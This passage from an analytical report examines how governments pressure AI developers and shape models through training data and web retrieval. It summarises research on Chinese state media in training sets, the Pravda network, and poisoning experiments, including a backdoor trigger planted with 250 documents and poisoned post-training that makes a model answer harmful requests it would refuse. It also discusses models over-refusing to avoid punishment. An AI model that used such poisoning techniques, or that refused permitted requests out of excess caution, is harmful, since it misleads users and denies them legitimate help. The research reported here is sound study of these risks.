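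The danger is greater for information about people than for information about attacks. A list of malicious software or hacked accounts is useful to a developer and reveals little about its critics. A file on people who have threatened a data center is sometimes necessary, because some people do attack data centers, but it can grow to include people who only object to them.

### Pressure without orders

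Officials can also get what they want by making an example of one company. Lin described the measures against Anthropic as an attempt to deter others, presumably AI companies and defense contractors, and some evidence suggests they did. Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of large AI companies said the measures would chill debate among the people who understand the technology best. At the February meeting, Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Developers learn from such comments that the government rewards suppliers who don't object.

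The First Amendment limits such pressure. In a 2024 case about a New York official who urged insurers to stop dealing with the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not use business relationships to suppress speech. Lin relied on that case. She also asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

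Lin could act within a month because Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment, and much of the reason for it, on social media. A private call leaves a judge much less to examine. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, there was no order for a court to review. Social media companies faced similar requests from officials during the pandemic. A company that gives in may never admit that it felt pressure, so such pressure probably works more often than the known cases suggest.

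### Foreign customers

A foreign ministry or bank that uses an American model has to consider whether American officials could read its questions or influence the answers. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on transferring personal data to the United States, partly because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. A developer known to share information with the security agencies might find it harder to sell to European governments.

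The evidence from 2026 mostly points the other way, though. The customers who called Anthropic in alarm were afraid of dealing with a company that had angered the government. In the American market, closeness to the government attracts customers, and a developer that earns most of its money there has little commercial reason to keep its distance. The infrastructure label alone doesn't seem to drive foreign customers away either. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have long belonged to a designated sector, information technology, and sell cloud services worldwide. Foreign customers probably care more about what the government can demand from a company than about the company's formal status.

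### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

As a customer, the administration has already made demands about the content of AI models' answers. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to favor what the order calls ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example. The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke these rules, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal.

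The order is milder in practice than its title suggests. It applies only to federal purchases, and a vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its model's standing instructions. An inspector can easily check whether a vendor has disclosed them, but judging neutrality itself requires someone to decide which answers are dogma. A developer could sell the government a separate version, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but that costs money, and a company may prefer to adjust the version everybody uses.

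Seven months after the order, Trump called Anthropic "woke" in a post because it refused to allow two military uses of its model. The dispute had nothing to do with diversity or historical accuracy. A vendor that wants to stay on good terms with officials therefore can't rely on the order's definitions to know what they will object to.

### China's rules and what Chinese models refuse

China has gone much further. Its 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, the developer keeps a set of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent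 of a separate set of questions that it should answer.

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether such priorities are reflected in what models refuse to do. They used ten models from American developers, Chinese developers and the open-weight community, which publishes models anyone can download. Comparing overall refusal rates was inconclusive because the gap between American and Chinese models depended on which models were chosen. The researchers therefore changed one feature of a request at a time and gave each version to the same model.

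In one experiment, researchers asked models for identical help with a political activity set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. In another, the researchers varied whether the request supported or opposed the government and whether it would help people act together. The potential for collective action had the stronger effect, raising refusals even when the proposed gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern in human censorship on the Chinese internet, where censors leave up much criticism but remove posts that could bring crowds together.

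The models were cruder than the human censors. They also refused some criticism that would not organize anyone, although they could tell criticism from organizing when the researchers tested them. When users wrote in Chinese, the models deflected questions more often than they openly refused them. The strictest models were not the hardest to bypass by rewording a request.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern, since Chinese models also differ from American ones in training data and design. But their explanation for the crudeness is plausible and applies outside China. A company that expects punishment for answering too much, but little for refusing too much, will refuse more than the state requires. The 5 percent cap suggests that Chinese regulators anticipated this. American developers face no such rules, but a developer that has to guess what officials want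 has the same reason to be overcautious.

The study also supports the worry about foreign trust. The gap between requests about China and those about other countries appeared even in models with openly published weights. A user in Brazil who runs one of these models on a private computer may therefore run into political limits that suit Beijing, with no Chinese official involved. Such limits are also harder to notice than the deletion of posts on a platform, which researchers can count, because usually only the user who asked the question sees a refusal.

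### Whether written rules would protect a company

Supporters of designation have a strong reply, which is that the government put pressure on Anthropic without designating it as critical infrastructure. It used purchasing law and social media posts in February and export controls in June, and neither step required making AI a critical infrastructure sector. Built In's *What Happens When Private AI Becomes National Infrastructure?* (2026), an opinion piece from March, argues that once a privately built technology becomes essential to national security, the state will seek influence over it. It cites railroads in wartime and steel during industrial mobilization. If so, a developer can't keep the state at a distance and can only choose whether the pressure comes under written rules.

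Refusing government work would spare a developer some disputes, but it would not put the developer out of the government's reach. Advocates of distance can answer that Anthropic was never at a distance. It had a Top Secret clearance and classified customers, and the dispute began over a usage clause in a contract. A developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon would have had no such clause. But the punishment also affected customers with no military connection, and the June export controls applied to models that the company sold to the public.

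The two court cases show that written rules protect a company only when Congress drafts them narrowly and judges are willing to enforce them. The law in the California case required Hegseth to consult his procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and explain to Congress which alternatives he had considered. He sent Congress no such explanation, which gave Lin a ground for ruling against him that did not depend on his motives. The 2018 act also requires a written finding about less intrusive measures, but it defines risk loosely enough that the majority found Anthropic fitted the definition.

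Designation alone would provide neither, because it would not restrict what officials may ask of a developer, and a president who creates the sector by memorandum could change its terms without Congress. The reply is a better argument for a statute that limits officials as well as companies, and the safeguards such a statute needs depend on the threats it has to meet.

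## How far states can shape what models learn

Most proposals for protecting frontier developers assume that an outsider can change a model by changing the text it learns from. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether a foreign state can do this.

How far a state can shape what models learn depends on the kind of influence. A government that controls its newspapers may slant a model without meaning to, because its press fills the web with one account of events while its censors delete others. A propaganda agency may publish articles for models to learn from. A saboteur may want to plant a phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever a user types it. Proof that one of these works is weak evidence that the others do, but people who write about "AI poisoning" often don't distinguish between them.

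### Scripted news in Chinese training data

The fullest evidence on unplanned influence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), which reports six linked studies, five of them on China. The researchers started with two collections of state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected, whether or not it appears in an official outlet. One held 530,694 newspaper articles, many from commercial papers, that followed scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's political thought.

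The researchers then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted a page as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied the same source.

About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language documents, matched official text. The share was much higher on subjects where the party controls the wording most closely. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name, while pages about soccer or the weather stayed close to the overall rate.

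Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is more independent, supplied far fewer pages. Pages that matched state text outnumbered pages from Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to one. The ratio was 12 to one when the researchers searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, which is probably the fairer comparison because it also counts copies on other sites.

Only 12 percent of the matching pages came from a known government or news website. The rest were on other sites that had picked up the wording, so a developer that excluded the known websites would still collect most of the matching pages. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Russian propaganda in search results, where a blocklist of known outlets missed most of the pages that supported the propaganda.

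The count also leaves out the effect of censorship. A government shapes the record by deleting criticism as well as by publishing praise, and a search for matching text cannot find deleted articles. Removing the official text from a training set would not restore the missing criticism.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the companies' models had memorized phrases typical of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases and checked whether it supplied the rest. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Since models memorize only a small part of their training text, this is good evidence that the training data included the official wording. It doesn't show how much of that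 wording the data included or whether it affected the opinions the models express.

### What extra training did to one model

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2, a Meta model with openly published weights. The ideal test would be to train a large model twice, once with the text and once without, but that is too expensive. They used the version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, whose original training had included little Chinese text and almost no Chinese state media.

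The researchers trained one copy of a model on scripted news, another on other state-controlled news about similar subjects from the same years, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. All the copies then went through the same post-training in English. The researchers asked each copy 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and a separate model, GPT-4o, judged whether the copy or the original gave the answer more favorable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked the copy about half the time.

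After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favorable answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons. Other state news and ordinary web pages moved the model in the same direction, but less, so the scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese text in general. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered that it was, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that it was a democracy. The slant also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some written characters with Chinese.

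The experiment probably overstates how much the same articles would affect a commercial model. Llama 2 learned from the state articles last, and the latest training text tends to influence a model most. It had also seen little other Chinese text that could offset them. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' summary for the political science website Good Authority, asks readers to interpret the result cautiously because of the order of training. The experiment does establish that official news can change a model's political answers, and that a few thousand articles can be enough under favorable conditions.

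### The same question in two languages

A model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media had influenced commercial models, the models' answers about China should therefore be friendlier to the government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues preregistered this prediction, then had nine research assistants compare pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each came from. The assistants picked the Chinese-language answer as more favorable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for other questions, which is about what guessing would give.

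The researchers repeated the test on more models, with another model as judge. The gap between languages was wider in the larger, more capable models. Claude Opus gave the friendlier answer in Chinese 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.8 percent for the smaller Claude Sonnet. The pattern also held for questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the political requests in the ChatGPT sample were for writing, such as a school essay or a work document, so some of the slant may reach readers who never used a chatbot.

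A gap between languages could have other causes. Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do, with or without instructions from the party. In the Llama experiment, scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text. That is evidence against part of this objection, but the experiment can't be used to determine how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from the state.

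The last study therefore looked beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language, so that one government's control of the press would affect much of the available text. They asked four commercial models about each country's politics in that language and in English. The lower a country ranked for press freedom, the more its own language tended to produce the friendlier answer about those in power. In the freest countries, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

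This is a correlation, and countries without a free press also differ from others in wealth and in how much their citizens write online. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The pattern held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the point of comparison. It did not appear when they asked the same questions about the United States and China, so the models were not simply more polite in certain languages. Self-censorship by citizens who fear the government would produce the same pattern, but it is also a result of state control.

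The models in the published tests date from 2023 to 2025, and most are now obsolete. For the paper's release, Waight and colleagues repeated the main audits on current models and put the results on a companion website. Good Authority reports that GPT-5.5 showed the same relationship between press freedom and friendly answers across 38 countries. This matters because the relationship persisted after developers had two more years to improve their data and post-training.

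The researchers describe the influence they measured as indirect and probably unintentional, a side effect of media control that predates chatbots. But they expect governments to start exploiting it, and the incentives favor authoritarian ones. State outlets rarely charge readers, while many independent newspapers have put up paywalls or gone to court to keep AI companies from using their articles.

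Training text doesn't determine a model's politics in any simple way, though. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested openly published models adapted for Ukrainian or Russian users. The Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least when asked in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. They concluded that the mix of text, the languages covered and the form of the question mattered more than a model's national origin. So a developer can't assume that training a model on local text will make it resist a neighbor's propaganda.

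### State media in 114 languages

The *Nature* paper traced one government's text in detail. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) counted the output of many governments. Li, Haider and colleagues took a list of state media outlets from State Media Monitor, which rates how much governments control them, and pulled every page from those outlets out of FineWeb, a pair of open training sets based on Common Crawl. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages, or about 58 million excluding repeated copies from different crawls. Public broadcasters such as the BBC are included as state media but classed as independent.

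In the English part, outlets under government control supplied 39 percent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Most of the change came in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. In 2024 the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of what it had been, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers. Much of the recent rise therefore came from the loss of independent broadcasters' pages rather than a surge of propaganda.

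State media of every kind made up only 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39 to 93 percent. Multiplying the two sets of figures puts controlled outlets at about 0.14 percent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.18 percent in 2025, a much smaller increase. The share would be higher among news pages, as Li and colleagues point out, and news matters most for questions about current politics.

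The figures for "controlled" media can also include the American government's own broadcasts. The United States is the largest source of English-language state media in the collection, with 15.7 million pages, and 58.3 percent of them count as controlled. In 2025, State Media Monitor reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the federal body behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to all years. Under the earlier labels, every American page would have counted as independent. The reclassification doesn't explain the rise in the controlled share, which is still steep with the 2022 labels, from 33 to 82 percent.

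State media probably have the most influence in languages with little other text. State outlets supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in the collection, 8.3 percent of the Turkmen and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian, compared with 1 percent of the Russian and 0.2 percent of the Chinese. Independent outlets can also supply a large share of the text in a small language. Public broadcasters, for example, account for 7.7 percent of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian. The Chinese figure is not directly comparable with the 1.64 percent in *Nature*, because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared.

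The volume of articles also varies between opponents in the same conflict. Among the English-language articles that Li and colleagues analyzed, 215,984 came from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from controlled Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles covered events around the world, including the Libyan civil war and Edward Snowden's asylum, while the Ukrainian ones were mostly about Ukraine. One Russian outlet wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, and a Ukrainian one wrote that Russia had annexed it.

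The team also asked four models about 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them, and let the models retrieve from different collections of articles. Articles from a country's state media pushed answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest with English-language articles, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

Reading Wikipedia made the models' English answers agree more often with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight tests. Reading state media reduced that agreement in eight of 16 tests and raised it in two. When a model could read the state media of every country with a claim, its answers became more consistent across languages but no more accurate, and they agreed least with Wikipedia.

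The experiment used old models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and the researchers have not yet repeated it on current ones. They also chose what the models could read, whereas a real chatbot searches the much larger web.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages, is the most strongly suspected case of a deliberate campaign. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign influence online, exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. The Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company Check First counted more than 3.7 million articles, mostly recycled from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels.

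The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, estimated that the Pravda network publishes at least 3 million articles a year. It calls this LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of slanted material so that AI models will learn or cite it. Researchers have since found chatbots citing Pravda pages, but those chatbots were reading the pages as they answered.

The case for an AI motive is mostly circumstantial. The network publishes far more than anyone could read, so machines are a more plausible audience than people. Some developers have acted on that interpretation. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes removing the network's sites from the model's training data. But search traffic and habit could also explain the volume, and no one has published an order telling the network's operators to target AI models.

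Such evidence does exist for a different Russian operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, Bloomberg, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions for spreading Kremlin disinformation. The files describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through imitation Wikipedias, fake think tanks and news sites. A January 2026 document about Germany reported 200,000 finished web pages and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Bloomberg independently confirmed that 42 of the sites in the files existed.

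The leak removes most of the doubt that at least one contractor intended to influence what AI models learn, but it provides no evidence that the effort worked. A contractor that bills the Kremlin by the month has reasons to set impressive targets, and "training" an AI platform may only mean publishing pages where its crawler could find them. The imitation Wikipedias that Bloomberg found for Armenia went offline in June when their hosting company suspended them.

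The leak also qualifies the view that state influence on models has been unintentional. Waight and colleagues described models from before 2026 and governments' long-standing control of their own press. Their conclusion can still be right for China's newspapers while a Russian contractor tries to influence models on purpose.

### What an audit of Common Crawl found

In April 2026 DFRLab checked Common Crawl, a common source of training data, for articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. *Pravda in the pipeline* reports that Common Crawl held 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages, so even if one crawl had held all 40,000, they would have made up only about one page in 50,000.

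The lab then tested whether a model had learned the articles. It used the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, before post-training. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether it continued the text word for word. They could not run this test for the Pravda network because Llama's training data ends in December 2023 and the network published most of its articles later. The audit therefore shows that Pravda pages are in the archive, but not whether any model has learned from them.

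The result was clearer for older Russian material. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the state outlet RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl saved that article at least 17 times in 2023, and models memorize repeated text more readily. The model also completed a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster that had circulated through sites linked to Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms.

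Whether a campaign enters the training data seems to depend partly on luck. Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian operation that imitates Western news outlets, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, or the model may have learned from them without memorizing them. Most of Glassbridge's own articles never reached the archive because the sites' design left the crawler with empty pages.

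DFRLab draws stronger conclusions than these tests support. It argues that Pravda articles will almost certainly skew future models on subjects that matter to Russia, and that successful poisoning permanently compromises a model. A model that reproduces an RT article has memorized it but may not endorse it. Models can also reproduce dictators' speeches and advertisements for miracle cures without endorsing them when asked for their view. DFRLab did not ask a finished chatbot whether the laboratory story was true, which is what would matter to a user.

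Smaller developers have more reason to worry, as DFRLab notes. They depend more on public archives and often filter them less. A law limited to the biggest spenders would also leave these developers out.

### A trigger phrase and 250 documents

The lab cites an experiment often summarized in discussions of poisoned AI as "250 documents can compromise a model". *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, tested whether an attacker needs more bad documents to corrupt a bigger model. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models safer because the same percentage of a larger dataset is more documents.

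Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase. A model with this backdoor would produce nonsense after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

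The finding is important because it means that a larger training set does not by itself protect a model from poisoning. However, the poisoned documents taught models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, not to express a different opinion. A trigger phrase is rare by design, so nothing else in the training data contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about it, whereas a claim about who owns Crimea has to compete with everything else written on the subject. A propagandist also wants to influence answers to ordinary questions, which would not contain a trigger. The experiment provides no evidence that 250 articles would be enough to do that.

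In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues used a backdoor trigger to make a model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They also poisoned post-training data so that, whenever the trigger was present, a model answered harmful requests it would normally refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. But an attacker would first have to gain access to the developer's own post-training examples, which ordinary security can protect.

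The largest of the 72 models had about one-thirtieth as many parameters as the Llama model that DFRLab used. The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant up to the scale of frontier models, or that pattern may break down somewhere above 13 billion parameters. For sabotage, it is prudent to assume that the pattern holds, because wrongly assuming otherwise would harm everyone who uses the model.

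### Comments on other people's websites

A government can publish as much as it likes on its own websites, but developers can block those sites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) examines public comments on ordinary web pages, a route that is harder to block. The researchers inserted text into saved copies of pages, without posting anything on real sites, and ran the copies through the same steps that a developer uses to prepare training data.

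Very little text survived, because most pages have no comments and the filters that remove low-quality pages discarded most of those that do. An attempt on a randomly chosen page had an estimated 0.13 percent chance of ending up in the training data. But the web is so large that if every attempt were made, the affected documents would outnumber all the Wikipedia articles in the open training set used in the study. Text in advertisements, which the study also tested, did not get through.

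The second half of the work is closer to propaganda than the trigger experiment. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data containing short passages that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured which of the two the models preferred. When the passages made up a thousandth of the training text, the favored company won 71.5 percent of comparisons in the largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, up from 52.5 percent in a model trained without them. When they made up only a hundred-thousandth, the shift was still 11 percentage points.

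Ordinary post-training removed most of the effect, even without any attempt to correct the bias. The 19-point shift in the largest model fell to less than 3 points. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of its bias, while the larger ones kept less than 15 percent. If the trend continues at greater sizes, a frontier model's post-training would erase much of such a campaign's effect. DFRLab's warning that only a complete retraining can repair a poisoned model looks too pessimistic for bias of this kind.

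In the Llama experiment in *Nature*, by contrast, the slant toward Beijing survived post-training. Waight and colleagues used a larger model and much longer texts, concentrated at the end of training, which may explain the difference. Opinions about a government may also be more persistent than a preference between aircraft makers, because they connect to many other things in the model. Neither team's results can separate these explanations.

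Graf and colleagues' models are also hundreds of times smaller than the largest open ones, and the team modeled the filters of only one open project. Commercial developers may have better filters. The team measured bias by testing which of two sentences a model rated as more probable. This method is sensitive enough to detect a shift of a few points, which a user might never notice.

### What nobody has yet demonstrated

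There is good evidence that states influence models through training when the influence is broad and slow. Waight and colleagues found official text in training data, changed a model's answers by adding more of that text, and saw the expected pattern in commercial models across dozens of countries. Each result has other possible explanations, but it is unlikely that all of them would support the same conclusion for unrelated reasons. A government gains this influence by controlling for decades what its citizens can publish, and it can't easily aim the effect at a particular model or event.

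Nobody has yet shown that a deliberate campaign changed a leading model's answers through its training data, though the Pravda network may have done so. The network's articles are now old enough to be in recent models' training data, but outsiders cannot check because developers keep that data private. A developer could search its training data for the articles and compare how models trained before and after the network expanded answer questions on the subjects the articles cover. Legislators would learn more about this threat from the published results than from another count of articles.

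The gap in the evidence is a reason to be cautious about emergency powers, but a weaker reason for developers to wait to act. The influence researchers have documented best does not require a plan to deceive an AI system, and any government with a large public voice can have it, including the US government.

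## How far states can shape what models say when they search the web

A state can influence a chatbot's answers faster through web search than through training, but the developer can also end that influence sooner by blocking the sites the state uses. How strong the remedy should be depends on how much states can achieve before then. If they can sway answers only on obscure subjects, developers can probably treat propaganda as search engines have long treated spam, by adjusting which pages they trust. If they can sway answers that many voters read just before an election, developers' corrections may come too late, and a government role becomes easier to defend.

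Researchers have measured influence through retrieval more often than influence through training, because anyone can ask a chatbot a question and see which sites it cites. Published rates range from 5 percent to about 70 percent of answers, mostly because the studies asked different questions and counted different things.

### The dispute over the 33 percent figure

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested ten leading chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that may be publishing for machines. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.5 percent of answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2 percent and were inconclusive in 18.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. NewsGuard presented the result as a sign of LLM grooming, and many others cited the result.

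Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested that claim again in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit for Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. On one day in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 English-language questions, putting each question to each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 percent) cited a site in the network, but only four of those used the site to support the false claim.

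The choice of questions explains much of the gap between a third and a twentieth. Of the 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard's report, three asked about broad Russian claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five asked about details, such as names and places, that appeared only in the network's own stories. NewsGuard's questions produced 14 of the 34 citations to the network, the questions about details produced the other 20, and the questions about broad claims produced none.

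Alyukov and colleagues also complained that NewsGuard had not released its full list of questions. This complaint is serious, because nobody can interpret a failure rate without knowing how hard the questions were. Their complaint that NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it looks weak for the headline figure, since the published breakdown counts debunked answers separately.

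Their own audit covers one day, one language and models that developers have since replaced. Copilot produced almost all the links to the network, but Gemini agreed with false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers. Counting suspicious links is therefore a poor way for later studies to measure how often models give false answers.

### Data voids, natural and manufactured

The audit attributed the citations to data voids. When few reliable outlets have covered a subject, a search returns whatever exists, and the chatbot builds its answer from that. A user can read disinformation this way only if they ask a very specific question about a thinly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that these three conditions seldom occur together for ordinary users. They added that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets,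 so alarmed researchers can end up helping them.

But data voids are not always an alternative explanation to manipulation, because manipulation can also create them. An invented event has no honest coverage until someone denies it, so a propagandist who makes up a battle and describes it on fifty websites supplies everything there is to find. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids on purpose, and *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*, a commentary on the national security site The Cipher Brief, makes this point central to its case. NewsGuard's side had also moved closer. In June, three months after co-writing the original report, Sadeghi (2025) described in *AI and Data Voids* how propaganda exploits gaps in online information. The two sides then agreed on the mechanism but disagreed about how often it matters.

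Developers could do much to settle that by publishing aggregate figures on what people ask, as the audit recommended, because outsiders have to make up their own questions.

In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies disinformation, reported on how ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek answered questions about the war in Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state, many of them under EU sanctions, and questions slanted toward Russia drew more of these citations. This rate is higher than the audit's 8 percent partly because ISD counted every Russian state source instead of a single network. Chatbots were still citing a sanctioned outlet in summer 2026, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026).

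According to Riddle, an online magazine about Russia, the ISD results depended heavily on a question's topic and hardly at all on its language. Questions about NATO or peace talks led to pro-Kremlin sites far more often than questions about refugees. However, ISD tested five languages but not Russian, and that omission turned out to be important.

### Eighteen thousand answers about an election in Latvia

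*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which covered the 3 October 2026 parliamentary election in Latvia, a country with a large Russian-speaking minority. The researchers work with the Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, a research body that NATO accredits but does not command. Over ten weeks before and after the vote, they put 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results. The questions covered voting rules, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security. The researchers collected 18,263 answers and checked the sources each one cited.

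The researchers counted hostile-state sources both broadly and narrowly. Propastop, an Estonian blog that monitors propaganda, gives the narrow figures as well in its account of the research, *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026).

| Language of the question | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | Answers citing a source that a hostile state owns |
|---|---|---|
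| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

On 52 of the 54 questions, the Russian-language answers used such sources more often than the Latvian ones. A Latvian family could therefore get answers based on different sources by asking the same assistant the same question in Latvian and in Russian.

About half of the Russian figure comes from sources classed as influenced, rather than owned, by the state. The most frequently cited source overall was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. That judgment may well be right, but it concerns a local publisher's opinions, and an official who enforced it would be deciding which domestic news sites a chatbot may cite. A rule based on ownership would be easier to check and harder to abuse, and the gap between the languages is just as striking when only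 state-owned sources are counted.

The answers were mostly accurate where the researchers could check the facts. Claude, for example, used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to explain how Latvians vote, although Latvian officials publish the same information. This does readers little harm, except that it takes away a reason to trust Latvian officials first. The choice of sources matters more on contested subjects. Hostile-state sources appeared most often in answers about history, language policy and minority rights, and in as many as 80 percent of answers about whether Latvia's Russian speakers suffer discrimination. That question has no official answer to check against, so a model's response depends heavily on the sources it uses.

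Only 5.4 percent of the answers that cited the most-used hostile state media identified the source as such. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did not establish that these citations, or the lack of labels, changed any votes.

### Search habits more than a campaign

The Latvian results give reason to doubt that Moscow ran a special operation against the chatbots. Exposure did not increase as the vote approached, when a campaign aimed at the election should have been busiest. The covert Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of the hostile-state citations. Most came from institutions that operate openly, such as Russia's foreign ministry, state foundations and the state news outlet Sputnik.

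In a similar test during Sweden's 2026 election, covering 13,476 answers in five languages, 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers included hostile-state sources, compared with 0.1 percent of Swedish ones. The same gap appeared even though Russian speakers are a much smaller part of the Swedish electorate, which gave Moscow less reason to target them. Arabic and Somali answers stayed below 1 percent, so the problem evidently isn't minority languages in general.

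The assistants also differed too much for the supply of propaganda to be the whole explanation. Gemini cited hostile-state sources in 57.5 percent of its Russian-language answers, Claude in 41.4 percent, Google's AI Overviews in 20 percent and OpenAI's search in 16.8 percent. For state-owned sources alone, the highest rate was nearly ten times the lowest. All four draw on much the same web, and two of them belong to Google. A large part of the difference comes from each company's choices about which pages to fetch and trust, which are within its control.

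A search system that receives a question in Russian probably favors pages in Russian, and Russian state outlets publish many free ones about neighboring countries. This fits the data void theory only loosely, because Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found hostile-state sources most often on well-documented subjects, where there should be no void. But a subject can be well documented in Latvian and thinly covered in Russian, which may be why they advise public authorities to make reliable information available in several languages.

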